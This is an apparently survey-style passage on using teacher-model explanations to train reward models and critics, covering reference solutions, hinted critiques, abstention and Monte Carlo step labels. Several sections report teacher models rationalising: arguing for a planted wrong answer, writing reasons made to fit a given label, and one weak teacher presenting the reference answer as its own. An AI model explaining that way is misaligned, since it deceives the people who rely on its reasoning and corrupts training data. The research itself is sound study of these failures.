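Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Critique to Verify*, 2025) applied the idea to harder mathematics with a small teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, Mirror-Critique, trains both a policy that solves problems and a reward model that judges the solutions. They recorded the policy's attempts during its reinforcement learning and showed each one to the teacher alongside a correct solution. The teacher wrote a numbered critique ending in True or False, and a program kept only the critiques with the right verdict. This left 170,000 critiques for a student with 1.5 billion parameters and 116,000 for one with 7 billion.

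The prompt forbids phrases such as "ground truth" and "correct answer", presumably because the student will have no reference solution. The teacher's reasoning can still depend on the reference, because the teacher can state a result that it read there and never derived.

Yang and colleagues checked 30 critiques from each training set by hand and judged 80.0% and 76.7% of them accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1, used as a grader, rated slightly more of them accurate. With samples this small, the true rates could be from about 60% to 90%. Since all these critiques had passed the verdict filter, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the training data probably contained inaccurate reasoning. The audit did not include critiques written without the reference, so it can't show how many errors the reference prevented.

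Even the critique that the paper prints as an example contains an error. The problem is to find the fewest games among 16 teams such that any three teams include two that have played each other. The critique correctly rejects the answer 65 and gives the right calculation, 120 − 64 = 56. But it also states that the task is to avoid three mutually unconnected teams in the complement graph, which links teams that have *not* played. The condition actually applies to the graph of games, so a false statement enters the training set along with the correct verdict.

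At test time, the policy wrote 16 solutions per problem and the student wrote 16 critiques of each. The share of favourable critiques a solution received determined its weight in a vote on the final answer.

| Choosing among 16 solutions | 1.5B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without a reward model | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Student after imitating the critiques | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Student after further reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |
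| Skywork process reward model | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Imitation alone did about as well as majority voting, and most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on the verdict. The critiques were still useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, because the original models produced almost no usable critiques and often repeated the prompt. They also helped the system recognise doubtful answers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining to answer scored zero. The smaller policy scored 11.4 with majority voting, 20.5 with the imitating student and 32.7 with the student after reinforcement learning. Part of this difference arises because majority voting could not decline to answer.

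The two comparisons show that a small model can write useful training data when given a correct solution. Neither isolates the effect of providing that solution, so the model might have written some of the data without it.

### Reference actions for agents

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test on agents, language models that carry out tasks through tools over many turns. Its method, CAFT, trains policies, not reward models. A critic reviews each action the agent takes, explains any mistake in a sentence and writes the action the agent should have taken. The agent then learns to produce both the explanation and the corrected action.

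For customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, such as changing a flight booking or returning an order, the critic (Gemma 4 31B) received the reference actions, the evaluation criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. The researchers then had the critic review the same conversations without this information and trained the agents again.

| Agent | Before training | Critic without task information | Critic with task information |
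|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

Removing the task information cut success by 7.5 points on average. The loss was 12.4 points for the weakest agent but only 2.6 for Nemotron, a difference that could be chance in a test with 60 tasks. Giving the critic a much shorter prompt cut success by 5.8 points on average. So task knowledge helped more than detailed instructions on how to criticise, at least for two of the three agents.

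The experiment doesn't show which kind of knowledge mattered, because the researchers removed the actions, the criteria and the customer's instructions together. It also doesn't directly measure how accurate the explanations were. A critic with less information may also flag the wrong actions and propose worse corrections, and the researchers had no known labels for individual actions to filter these out. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from the explanations. In all eight combinations of agent and test, agents that learned only to explain their mistakes did better than agents that learned only the corrections, by 5.0 points on average.

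### When a solution helps with solving but not with finding errors

An audit at Meta, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), suggests the opposite. It studied policies that learn from a copy of themselves with a worked solution in its prompt. Three Qwen3 models were tested on problems that each model had failed to solve in 12 attempts. In a separate task, the models saw solutions cut off either before or after the first error and had to decide whether the work was correct so far.

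| Model | Worked solution | Hard problems solved | Flawed partial solutions flagged | Sound partial solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 2.9% | 23.0% | 56.0% |
| | Yes | 40.5% | 25.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 1.1% | 14.5% | 78.5% |
| | Yes | 64.2% | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.0% | 18.5% | 86.0% |
| | Yes | 58.6% | 16.5% | 89.0% |

The worked solution made the models much better at solving the problems but hardly changed how many errors they flagged. With the solution, the two larger models flagged three and four fewer errors out of 200 cases, differences too small to be evidence of harm. A smaller test on other problems was also unclear, since the 4B model flagged more errors with the solution and the 8B model flagged fewer.

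The low rates are partly due to how the models were tested. Up to a fifth of all replies were in the wrong format, and these counted as failures. The prompt also told the models not to solve the whole problem, which may have discouraged the calculations they needed for a comparison.

A model can use a solution well without comparing it with the flawed attempt. When the models were shown a worked solution and continued from a flawed start, they reached a valid result in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts, but they could have done this by starting over. Another check suggests that copying was common on the hard problems. When the solution turned a failure into a success, a third of the new answers closely reproduced it, and fewer than half were self-contained.

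*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of policy training and distinguishes two ways of using a reference. In one, the model has the reference in its prompt and only assigns probabilities to the words of an attempt. In the other, it writes a critique.

A reference solution alone did not locate the errors in an attempt for Qwen3-1.7B, but a critique written by GPT-5.2 did. The test measured how strongly the added text changed the model's probabilities just after the first error, compared with its effect after sound sentences in the same attempt. A score of zero means the change after the error was no larger than usual, and a score of one means it was one standard deviation larger. With the reference in its prompt, the model scored between −0.17 and 0.14 on three sets of problems. With the critique instead, it scored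 between 0.75 and 0.99.

The critics also saw a reference, so this result doesn't make critiques an alternative to references. It suggests that a model has to write out a comparison with the reference to benefit from it. How well this works depends heavily on the critic. The table gives the share of wrong attempts in which a critic quoted text within five sentences of a real error.

| Critic | Logic puzzles | Mathematics, easier set | Mathematics, harder set |
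|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 18% | 21% |

These figures are generous because each critic could list up to five places. The prompt also included both a reference and a hint that the final answer was wrong, and the researchers did not test the critics without the reference.

One critique shows how a weak teacher can use a reference without understanding the error. In a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, Liam says it is false that "Yara is a knave if and only if Yara is a knight." The quoted claim is always false, so Liam is telling the truth. The attempted solution treats his statement as false and concludes that he is a knave. GPT-5.2 identifies this mistake. Qwen3-1.7B, the weak teacher, lists five "errors", describes all five conclusions as correct, and then presents the reference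 answer as its own.

### Why the results differ

The teacher's strength explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5.2 located errors more than twice as often as Qwen3-8B, and the Meta audit tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. But size can't explain all of it, because the critic in CAFT had 31 billion parameters, and Mirror-Critique got mostly accurate critiques from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

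The figures also describe different stages. Yang and colleagues audited critiques that had already passed a verdict filter, while Qiu and Agarwal counted every reply. Filtering the judgements of their 8B model by verdict would remove its many wrong acceptances. From 200 flawed and 200 sound partial solutions, the filter would keep about 33 explanations that flag an error and 178 that approve the work. Most of the data would then have the right verdict, but a student could learn about finding errors from only 16% of it.

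How much a reference helps may also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had their teachers judge complete solutions, where a mismatch between final answers, such as 42 and 34, shows that something is wrong and prompts a search for the error. The partial solutions in the Meta audit ended before any answer, so this comparison was not possible. In customer service, a reference action names a particular order or flight, so a critic can see that an agent has cancelled the wrong one, whereas a sentence from a long mathematical argument may have no counterpart in the reference.

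A worked solution contains knowledge about the problem but not about the attempt being graded. In the proof study by Kong and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b graded reliably when it had an expert's notes on the proof it was grading. Similarly, Maniparambil and colleagues saw a clear reaction at the error when they supplied a critique of the attempt, but not when they supplied a correct solution. Notes on the attempt are the most useful thing to supply, but they are what the teacher is supposed to write. A developer who has only a worked solution should therefore choose a teacher strong enough to compare the solution with the attempt, and have it write out the comparison step by step.

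### Valid methods that depart from the reference

A reference can also mislead a teacher that treats every difference as an error. Consider another solution to the streaming problem:

> Hulu costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars in the bundle, and so does Disney Plus. With Netflix, streaming costs 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 dollars, so Tim saves 34.

This is correct, but its first calculation is the same one that made the earlier solution wrong, and the reference has (10 + 10) × 80% = 16 at that point. A teacher that compares the solution with the reference line by line may reject the step.

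If the teacher answers No because of the false objection, the filter discards the explanation, and the student's training data loses an example of an unusual method that works. If the teacher answers Yes because both solutions end in 34, the filter keeps an explanation that criticises a valid step.

The filter also fails when a solution uses an unusual method but gets a wrong answer because of an unrelated mistake. Suppose the solution added 8 + 8 + 10 to get 24, and Tim's saving came out as 36. The teacher might attribute the error to the price of 8 dollars and miss the faulty addition. Its verdict would still be right, so the explanation would pass the filter and teach the student to reject a valid method.

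The majority rule of Zhang and colleagues can worsen the loss of unusual methods. It drops a solution marked correct by the answer checker if at least half of the explanations reject it. This is sensible when the checker is wrong, but harmful when the teacher consistently objects to an unfamiliar approach.

It is hard to know how common such objections are. The Meta audit offers some indirect reassurance. The researchers did not count a different valid strategy as an error, and all three models accepted more of the sound partial solutions when given a worked solution. In the smaller test, though, the 4B model's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 66%. Neither test separated attempts that followed the reference from attempts that took another route.

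Some problems allow more than one answer. Maniparambil and colleagues excluded about half of their logic puzzles because the English wording was ambiguous, and a "wrong" answer often came from a legitimate alternative reading. They also found that when a reference solution was a raw train of thought, weaker critics mistook it for a second student solution, so they replaced those references with clean derivations.

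Zeng and colleagues use the prompt to address the risk that a critic will reject valid alternatives to the reference. They instruct their customer-service critic to pass any harmless, recoverable or cosmetic variation, and to pass an action when in doubt. The critic must also decide whether each action matters to the outcome, because without this question it tended to label every step a mistake. This leniency will also let some real errors pass.

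For mathematics, a developer could instead choose a reference that resembles the attempt. Among 50 model-written solutions per problem, there will often be a correct one that also prices Hulu and Disney Plus separately. Compared with that reference, the 8 dollars would no longer look like an error, and the faulty sum of 24 would stand out.

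## Telling a derived explanation from a rationalisation

A teacher model that is given the verdict on a solution can skip evaluating the solution and write a rationalisation, which is an explanation made to fit the verdict rather than derived from the evidence. If the teacher is given a reference instead, it still has to reach the verdict itself by comparing the solution with the reference.

The argument against training on such explanations is that a teacher given the answer can write reasons that do not depend on the evidence. These reasons look sound, so developers let them into the training set. A student that imitates them learns to assert instead of judge, because the teacher started from an answer that the student will not have in use. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about policies that learn from a copy of themselves with the answer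 in its prompt.

Researchers have tested all three steps on policies, classifiers and untrained judges, but not on reward models trained on hinted explanations. The results therefore apply to reward models only by analogy.

An explanation can be true even if the teacher worked backwards from the label. A teacher told that the streaming solution is wrong may recheck every line until it finds the uncounted service. Its explanation is then as true and decisive as one written without the hint, and may match it word for word. Only a change in the input distinguishes this teacher from one that rationalises. A teacher that rationalises would report a fault even if the label were wrong, whereas this one would recheck the solution and find none. Tests for rationalisation therefore change either the answer or the evidence and compare the outputs.

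### Giving the teacher a wrong answer

Ma and colleagues gave a small teacher, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, multiple-choice questions, each with a randomly chosen wrong answer, and had it write out its reasoning. A teacher that reasons from the evidence should mostly ignore that answer.

Even such a teacher will sometimes land on the wrong answer by mistake. If it answers correctly with probability $a$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, the chance of this on a question with $C$ options is

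$$\frac{1-a}{C-1}$$

With four options and an accuracy of 60%, the chance is about 13%.

| How often the teacher concluded with the wrong answer | Science (44 questions) | Biology (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the wrong answer in its prompt | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Chance rate for that teacher | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Teacher with no answer in its prompt | 15.9% | 12.5% |

The teacher that saw the wrong answer reached it four to five times as often as the teacher that did not. The second teacher can't follow an answer it never sees, so its results only confirm the chance rate. Because the samples are small, the first teacher's true rates could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, which is still far above chance.

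This supports the claim that a teacher can argue for an answer regardless of the evidence. It doesn't show how often a teacher given the *right* answer writes false reasons. A teacher that assumes the answer in its prompt is correct and looks for the best available reasons would fail this test, but it might find the true reasons whenever the answer is correct. The model was also small and had no instruction training, and the researchers left mathematics, where they expect the problem to be worst, for later work.

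Judges can behave this way too, and the Con-J method relies on this when it prompts a model to argue for the worse of two answers. A swap test on a judge has to allow for a higher chance rate. With only two possible verdicts, a teacher with accuracy $a$ reaches the wrong one at a rate of $1-a$ without any influence from the prompt, which is 20% of cases for a teacher that is right 80% of the time.

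Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested untrained judges with a different kind of misleading information. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document, each labelled as coming from a language model or from an older summarising program. The models judged the summaries first with false labels and then with true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same.

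In most of these pairs, both summaries were paraphrases of the same content by the same model, so the judges had little basis for a preference. A judge picking at random would change its choice about half the time, and the observed rates are well above that. But the false labels alone hardly moved the verdicts towards the summary the labels favored. Perhaps the judges took the correction itself as a sign to change their choices. The labels also named a source rather than a verdict, so this result is weaker evidence about hinted teachers than the answer swap.

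The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. This range is hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would be only about 0.5 apart by their formula.

### Whether rationalisations look sound

Some rationalisations are easy to spot. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) used a commercial model to explain the labels of Chinese language tasks, as training data for classifiers. For the task of deciding whether two questions match in meaning, they gave the model "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" with the false label "unmatched".

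The explanation starts with an admission that both questions ask for the same thing. It then raises the possibility that some broader context might call for a more precise expression, and ends with the conclusion that the questions do not completely match. The researchers call such explanations redundant and chaotic.

Two annotators rated the explanations on conciseness, comprehensiveness, coherence and faithfulness, and preferred those written with the correct label to those written without it. The researchers suggest that the label frees the model to concentrate on explaining. This result supports using hints, though part of the improvement comes from the rating scheme. The faithfulness score requires an explanation to fit the label, so an unaided explanation with a wrong verdict automatically loses marks. A fairer comparison would have first discarded the unaided explanations with wrong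 verdicts. The annotators also couldn't see how the model had arrived at its reasons, so they could judge only whether the reasons read well.

Explicit signs of reasoning backwards from the label are rare in this kind of data. Shi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "supports the given label" and found them in about 50 of 10,000 explanations. Annotators then rewrote those explanations, which keeps the student from referring to a label it won't have. This doesn't address explanations that reason backwards without using such phrases, or the subtler shortcuts reported in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted critiques.

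*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations that teacher models wrote with and without the correct label. Lee, Kim and colleagues used the explanations written with the label to train classifiers to decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". The two kinds of explanation had an average similarity of 91.6%, measured on numerical representations of their meaning.

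This suggests that the label changes little when the teacher doesn't need it. The comparison includes only images that the teacher judged correctly by itself, but hints matter most for the ones it gets wrong. The 91.6% figure also has no baseline. Two explanations of the same image and message will share much of their content even if they reach opposite verdicts, so the figure may be less impressive than it sounds.

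The best evidence that a teacher can work backwards from an outcome to the true reasons for it comes from software engineering. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) told a language model which code changes had failed their tests and asked it to explain the failures without seeing the tests. Where the model offered an explanation, it named specific defects, and 4 of the 5 claims that the researchers could check mechanically were correct. Two teams of engineers examined 11 of these failed changes without knowing the outcome, and each team missed 10. Five claims is a small sample, but knowing the outcome evidently helped the model find real faults that people had overlooked.

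So a rationalisation of a false label may be detectable, but an explanation worked backward from a true label often can't be told from a derived one, and may be just as good. For training data, checking directly whether the reasons are true, for example by critique matching, is more useful than guessing how the teacher found them.

### Changing the evidence

A second kind of test is to change a fact but not the answer. If an explanation cites the evidence that led to the verdict, removing that evidence should weaken the verdict.

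Lee and colleagues applied this test to their teachers. They used an image editor to weaken the features each explanation cited, then measured whether the teacher became less confident in its verdict. Confidence fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits. The explanations written with the label therefore cited evidence that affected the teacher's own judgement more often than chance would predict. The researchers again used only images that the teacher had judged correctly.

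They also tested the students before and after training on these explanations. The figures are averages over four students.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The image supports the explanation's claims | 61.5% | 79.3% |
| The explanation supports the verdict | 90.3% | 99.1% |
| Weakening the cited evidence lowers confidence | 75.1% | 65.7% |

Training made the explanations more accurate about the image and more consistent with the verdict, but the verdict depended less on the evidence they cited. Passing the first two checks also became a weaker sign that the verdict was correct. Before training, explanations passed both checks for 58% of correct verdicts and 51% of wrong ones. After training, they passed for 79% and 77%.

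The argument about rationalisation predicts this result, but hinted explanations may not be the cause. Students trained by reinforcement learning on the final verdict, without teacher explanations, became even less sensitive to the cited evidence, at 59.2%. One of the four students became more sensitive after learning from the teachers. The teachers' prompts asked for varied evidence, so the students may have learned to mention minor details along with decisive ones. Training a student on explanations written *without* the label would have helped to separate these causes, but the study did not do this. The students' verdicts did improve. For the student based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, balanced accuracy rose from 61.9% to 75.1%.

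Other results about students are just as ambiguous. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a student that learned from a teacher with the answer in its prompt improved only from 21.2% to 22.6% on average over four tasks. But the teacher's likely next words were almost the same as the student's, so the student had little to learn from it, good or bad.

For two of the four tasks, the same researchers used explanations from a much larger model that had seen the correct answers. They did this because training on answers alone had led student models to restate the answer instead of reasoning. With these explanations in their pipeline, accuracy on a 50-question biology test rose from 32% to an average of 56.7% over three runs.

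Shi and colleagues found that most ways of training on explanations gave worse classifiers than training on labels alone. Their smallest student averaged 73.4% with labels only and 61.3% when it learned to write an explanation before the label. But it reached 77.0% when they calculated the losses for labels and explanations separately, so that the long explanations no longer outweighed the short labels. The explanations were the same in both cases, so rationalisation can't account for the whole drop.

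In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict the relevant statute, the charge and the sentence in Chinese criminal cases, using explanations from a teacher that was given the court's judgment. People with legal training then edited one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. The prediction changed in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases before training, 61% after the policy was trained to imitate the teacher's explanations, and 83% after it was then trained with reinforcement learning.

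This policy therefore still responded to the facts after learning to imitate hinted explanations. Kang and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test doesn't establish this, because a classifier that writes no explanation could pass it by responding directly to the facts. To test whether the explanation matters, they would have had to change the explanation while keeping the facts the same.

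### Putting the evidence before the conclusion

Kang and colleagues first let their teacher model explain judgments freely, but its explanations started from the label and worked backwards. They then required four steps in a fixed order: extract the facts, match them with a statute, determine the charge and derive the sentence. The teacher still had the judgment as input. They trained a student model with each kind of explanation and kept everything else the same. The sentence score in the table is 1 for an exact prediction and falls as the error grows. For example, predicting 10 months instead of 12 scores 0.61.

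| Order of the teacher's explanation | Sentence score after imitation | Sentence score after reinforcement learning | Prediction follows the changed fact, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.404 | 0.522 | 60% |
| Facts first | 0.422 | 0.551 | 83% |

The sentence scores differ by less than 0.03, while the results of the changed-fact test differ by 23 percentage points. Measuring only the accuracy of the sentences would have missed most of the difference. Even after reinforcement learning, the student with answer-first explanations followed the changed facts no more often than the other student had before reinforcement learning.

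The order probably matters because a student that has learned to put the verdict first generates it before analysing the facts. With 500 cases, the gap is too large to be sampling error, although the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

Reasons generated in a fixed order can still be false. In one printed output, a man pushes his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour breaks a leg. The sentencing step recommends leniency because the man surrendered voluntarily. The printed facts don't include a surrender, though they may be abridged. Three legal experts rated the fully trained policy's reasoning on 800 cases. They approved 88% of the steps that extract facts but only 70% of those that derive the sentence.

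Tapwal and colleagues enforced the order more strictly. Their judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, each with a quotation, without giving a verdict. It can't edit these notes afterwards, and it scores the summaries from them alone. With this procedure, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the true labels appeared, compared with 76% to 85% without it.

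Much of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, judges that used locked notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, whereas ordinary judges almost never did. A tie is the right verdict for summaries with the same content, so this is an improvement, but it doesn't show that locked notes help a judge find the better of two answers that differ.

The researchers also tried a prompt that listed the four criteria without locking anything, and the revision rate stayed at 76% to 82%. They describe the prompt as reasoning before the decision, but the output format they print puts the verdict before the explanation. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the lock is necessary or whether writing the evidence first would be enough.

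Neither study tried the obvious combination, in which the teacher writes and locks its notes before learning the correct verdict. The notes then couldn't be tailored to the verdict. But if the teacher missed the fault unaided, its notes would contain nothing to support the verdict, so the hint would help little on the hard cases it is meant for. The teacher would also need to be allowed to say that it can't explain the verdict.

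### Letting the teacher abstain

Shahidi and colleagues let their teacher explain a label, correct it, or abstain, in which case the example is dropped. Their method improves a judge of code changes by rewriting its prompt, without training a reward model or changing any weights. The labels come from ordinary development work, where a change passes or fails its tests, or the developers accept or abandon it. The teacher sees exactly what the judge will see, plus the label.

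The rule addresses the weak point in training on hinted explanations, which is that the student judge has less information than the teacher. If a label can't be explained from the material the judge sees, no explanation can teach the judge to predict it.

In one experiment, 13 of 85 code changes had failed tests that neither the teacher nor the judge could see. The teacher abstained on 12 of these 13 failures because the code looked correct to it, and it never abstained on a change that had passed. Engineers also had trouble spotting such failures. Of 25 on which the teacher had abstained, one team missed 23 and the other missed 22.

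The researchers then tested abstention against wrong labels. They took 185 changes that developers had accepted or abandoned, reversed a quarter of the labels at random, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher.

| Label shown to the teacher | Label was wrong | Label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Set aside 13 of 24 | Set aside 16 of 73 |
| Accepted | Set aside 3 of 22 | Set aside 6 of 66 |

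The share of wrong labels fell only modestly, from 24.9% to 20.4%, because the teacher kept 30 of the 46 wrong labels although it could abstain. Nearly all the gain came from good changes mislabeled as abandoned. The teacher has to name a defect to explain why a change failed, and it may notice that it can't, whereas it can explain a success by reporting that it found nothing wrong. The researchers also wrote the prompt to protect good changes, and they suggest adjusting it for other purposes.

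In a second set, where the defects were invisible in the code, wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%. But the teacher set aside 20 of the 27 genuine failures, almost as high a share as of the false ones (19 of 21). Dropping every change labeled a failure would have worked just as well.

Abstention can therefore remove the examples most useful for calibrating a judge. In the setting with hidden tests, the teacher abstained on most of the failures in the training data, and the calibrated judge caught only 5 of 13 failures in the validation set, though this was still better than the original prompt, which passed everything. Shahidi and colleagues don't report results for a judge calibrated on the same labels without abstention, so the effect of abstention on the final judge is unknown.

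A high abstention rate can suggest that the labels depend on information missing from the code. Among 512 changes with their original labels, the teacher abstained on 60% of those abandoned after review but only 5.5% of those accepted. Where reviewers had written down why they rejected a change, they cited a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes that the teacher explained, but for only 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. The other reasons included duplicate work and a program that closes inactive changes. A judge can't learn such reasons from the code, however well the teacher explains them, so the developers would have to give the judge more information.

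## Generating feedback on each step

A teacher that explains the verdict on a whole solution can criticise any step, or none in particular. Feedback on each step leaves less room for vague reasons, because each step needs its own verdict and a reason that fits it. For example, the generative process reward model in *ScalePRM* writes a rationale for each step and labels the step correct or incorrect before going on to the next, then ends with a Yes or No on the final answer. To produce such training text, developers have to define what "correct" means for a step, and they need trustworthy step labels to check the teacher's labels against.

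### Valid steps and promising steps

A "correct" step can be one that is valid (it follows from the problem and the earlier steps) or one from which the solution can still reach the right answer. A step often meets both definitions or neither, but not always. Pricing the streaming bundle at 8 dollars is an invalid step, yet a solver who continues from it may notice that 8 dollars pays only for Hulu, add another 8 for Disney Plus, and correctly conclude that Tim saves 34. Conversely, a valid opening to an Olympiad problem may leave most solvers stuck.

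Only a person or a model that reads the step can judge whether it is valid. If the final answer is known, a program can estimate the chance of still reaching it, using a method called Monte Carlo estimation. A language model, the completer, continues the solution $N$ times from the step in question. If $M$ of the continuations reach the known answer, the estimate is

$$\text{MC} = \frac{M}{N}$$

Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from the 8-dollar step and repairs the error in three of them. The estimate is 3/8, or 0.375. Some developers use this number as a soft label. Others use a hard label, which usually counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so the 8-dollar step would be labeled "correct".

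Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, where the sixth step of a solution contains an obvious error but the completer still reaches the right answer. They also estimated the correctness of 1,000 steps that people had labeled, and some of the steps labeled wrong had at least one successful continuation.

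Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem, because it makes invalid steps more likely to be labeled "correct". If the completer repairs an error 5% of the time, the invalid step has a 34% chance of a "correct" label with 8 continuations and a 99.9% chance with 128. With few continuations, more valid steps are labeled incorrect. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after a valid step in a hard problem, all 8 continuations fail 43% of the time.

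Comparing the estimate with an earlier one helps. Sun and colleagues divide the current estimate by the one at the start of the problem and accept the step if the ratio is above 0.5. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, divide it by the estimate just before the step and require a ratio of at least 0.8. In this example, which uses invented shares, the completer solves the streaming problem 90% of the time before any step is written.

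| Step | Continuations that reach 34 | Any success | Compared with the start | Compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix costs 10 dollars a month. | 90% | Correct | Correct (1.00) | Correct (1.00) |
| A year of cable costs 720 dollars. | 65% | Correct | Correct (0.72) | Incorrect (0.72) |
| The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars. | 25% | Correct | Incorrect (0.28) | Incorrect (0.38) |

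Both ratios catch the error. The one that compares each step with the step before also rejects the yearly price of cable, which is true but distracts the completer. Zhao and colleagues intend this, because they want a positive label to mean that a step is both correct and beneficial. But a negative label on a true step would make a poor hint, because a teacher told to explain it would have to find fault with a true statement.

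Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 steps labeled with their ratio. In Best-of-128 on 500 problems from MATH, it raised the accuracy of a small policy, Gemma2-2B, to 38.0%. Accuracy was 35.8% with a reward model trained on the 800,000 human step labels of PRM800K, and 34.6% with one trained on the Monte Carlo labels of an earlier dataset, Math-Shepherd. This suggests the ratio is useful for choosing answers, but Best-of-N doesn't test whether the labels are valid. Their estimate also weights each continuation instead of simply counting. As printed, the formula gives more weight to less probable continuations, which seems to be the opposite of what they intended.

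In *FunPRM* (2026), a reward model for code, the researchers use Monte Carlo scores only as starting values and correct them during training.

### Monte Carlo labels compared with a judge and with people

The January 2025 study of process reward models by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team is the most thorough comparison of label sources. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, human labels gave the best reward model and Monte Carlo labels the worst. The order reversed by small margins in best-of-8 tests, where the reward model picks one of eight sampled answers.

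The researchers collected 860,000 model-written solutions to problems with known answers. They labeled every step with Monte Carlo estimates, using the any-success rule, and then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the same steps. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied about 264,000 samples. The table gives results for the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | Grade school: first error found | Grade school: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
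|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judging model | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Monte Carlo labels work best on grade-school problems. A good completer nearly always solves these, so eight failures in a row are strong evidence of an error. On Olympiad-level problems, the completer often fails even after valid steps. The reward model trained on these labels rejected almost half of the correct solutions and still seldom found the real error in incorrect ones, apparently because it had learned to mark down solutions to hard problems in general. The reward model trained on the judging model's labels has the opposite fault and accepts nearly everything.

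Monte Carlo and the judge labeled the same solutions, so their results can be compared directly. The human labels cover other solutions, all to MATH problems, so their advantage may partly come from the data. Still, training on the human labels generalised best to the harder problems, with less than a third as many samples.

### Keeping the solutions on which both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge put the first error at the same step, or both indicate no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

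Agreement is informative when the two methods rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each method finds the first error in half of all flawed eight-step solutions, and otherwise picks evenly among the seven other steps and "no error". If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right step in 25% of cases and on the same wrong result in 3%, so about 89% of the labels that pass the filter are right, up from 50%. But if both methods always report "no error" when they fail, they also agree on a wrong result in 25% of cases, and the filter doesn't improve accuracy. This is a realistic danger, because the judge may overlook the same errors that the completer easily repairs.

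In the experiment, the filtered data gave a much better ProcessBench score than the Monte Carlo labels alone, but only about the same score as the judge's labels alone. The best-of-8 score hardly changed. The filter reduced the amount of training data but not the labeling work, because both methods first had to label all 860,000 solutions.

A larger experiment with three million samples, half of which passed the filter, gave clearer benefits. Before filtering, hard and soft labels performed about equally. Filtering improved both, and hard labels then did much better than soft ones. As the researchers raised the share of successful continuations required for a hard label from 1/8 to 7/8, the results got steadily worse. This doesn't contradict the ratio of Sun and colleagues, because a ratio allows for a problem's difficulty, while a fixed threshold penalises valid steps in hard problems.

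The final 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.5% on ProcessBench, above the 61.2% of the much larger model that had judged its training data. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3%. These models apparently used the larger pool of solutions, so the improvement over the earlier 46.5% isn't due only to the filter.

### Why the two tests disagree

Because Best-of-8 checks only final answers, a reward model can even lose a point for correctly giving a low score to a lucky solution.

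ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over the four parts of the test, the reward model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 3.8%. The two final models found it in 53.9% and 58.1%. Every other open process reward model in the comparison scored below 50%.

Some process reward models behave much like models that score only the whole solution. Four of the open models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the final answer, and the lowest score largely determines how a solution ranks.

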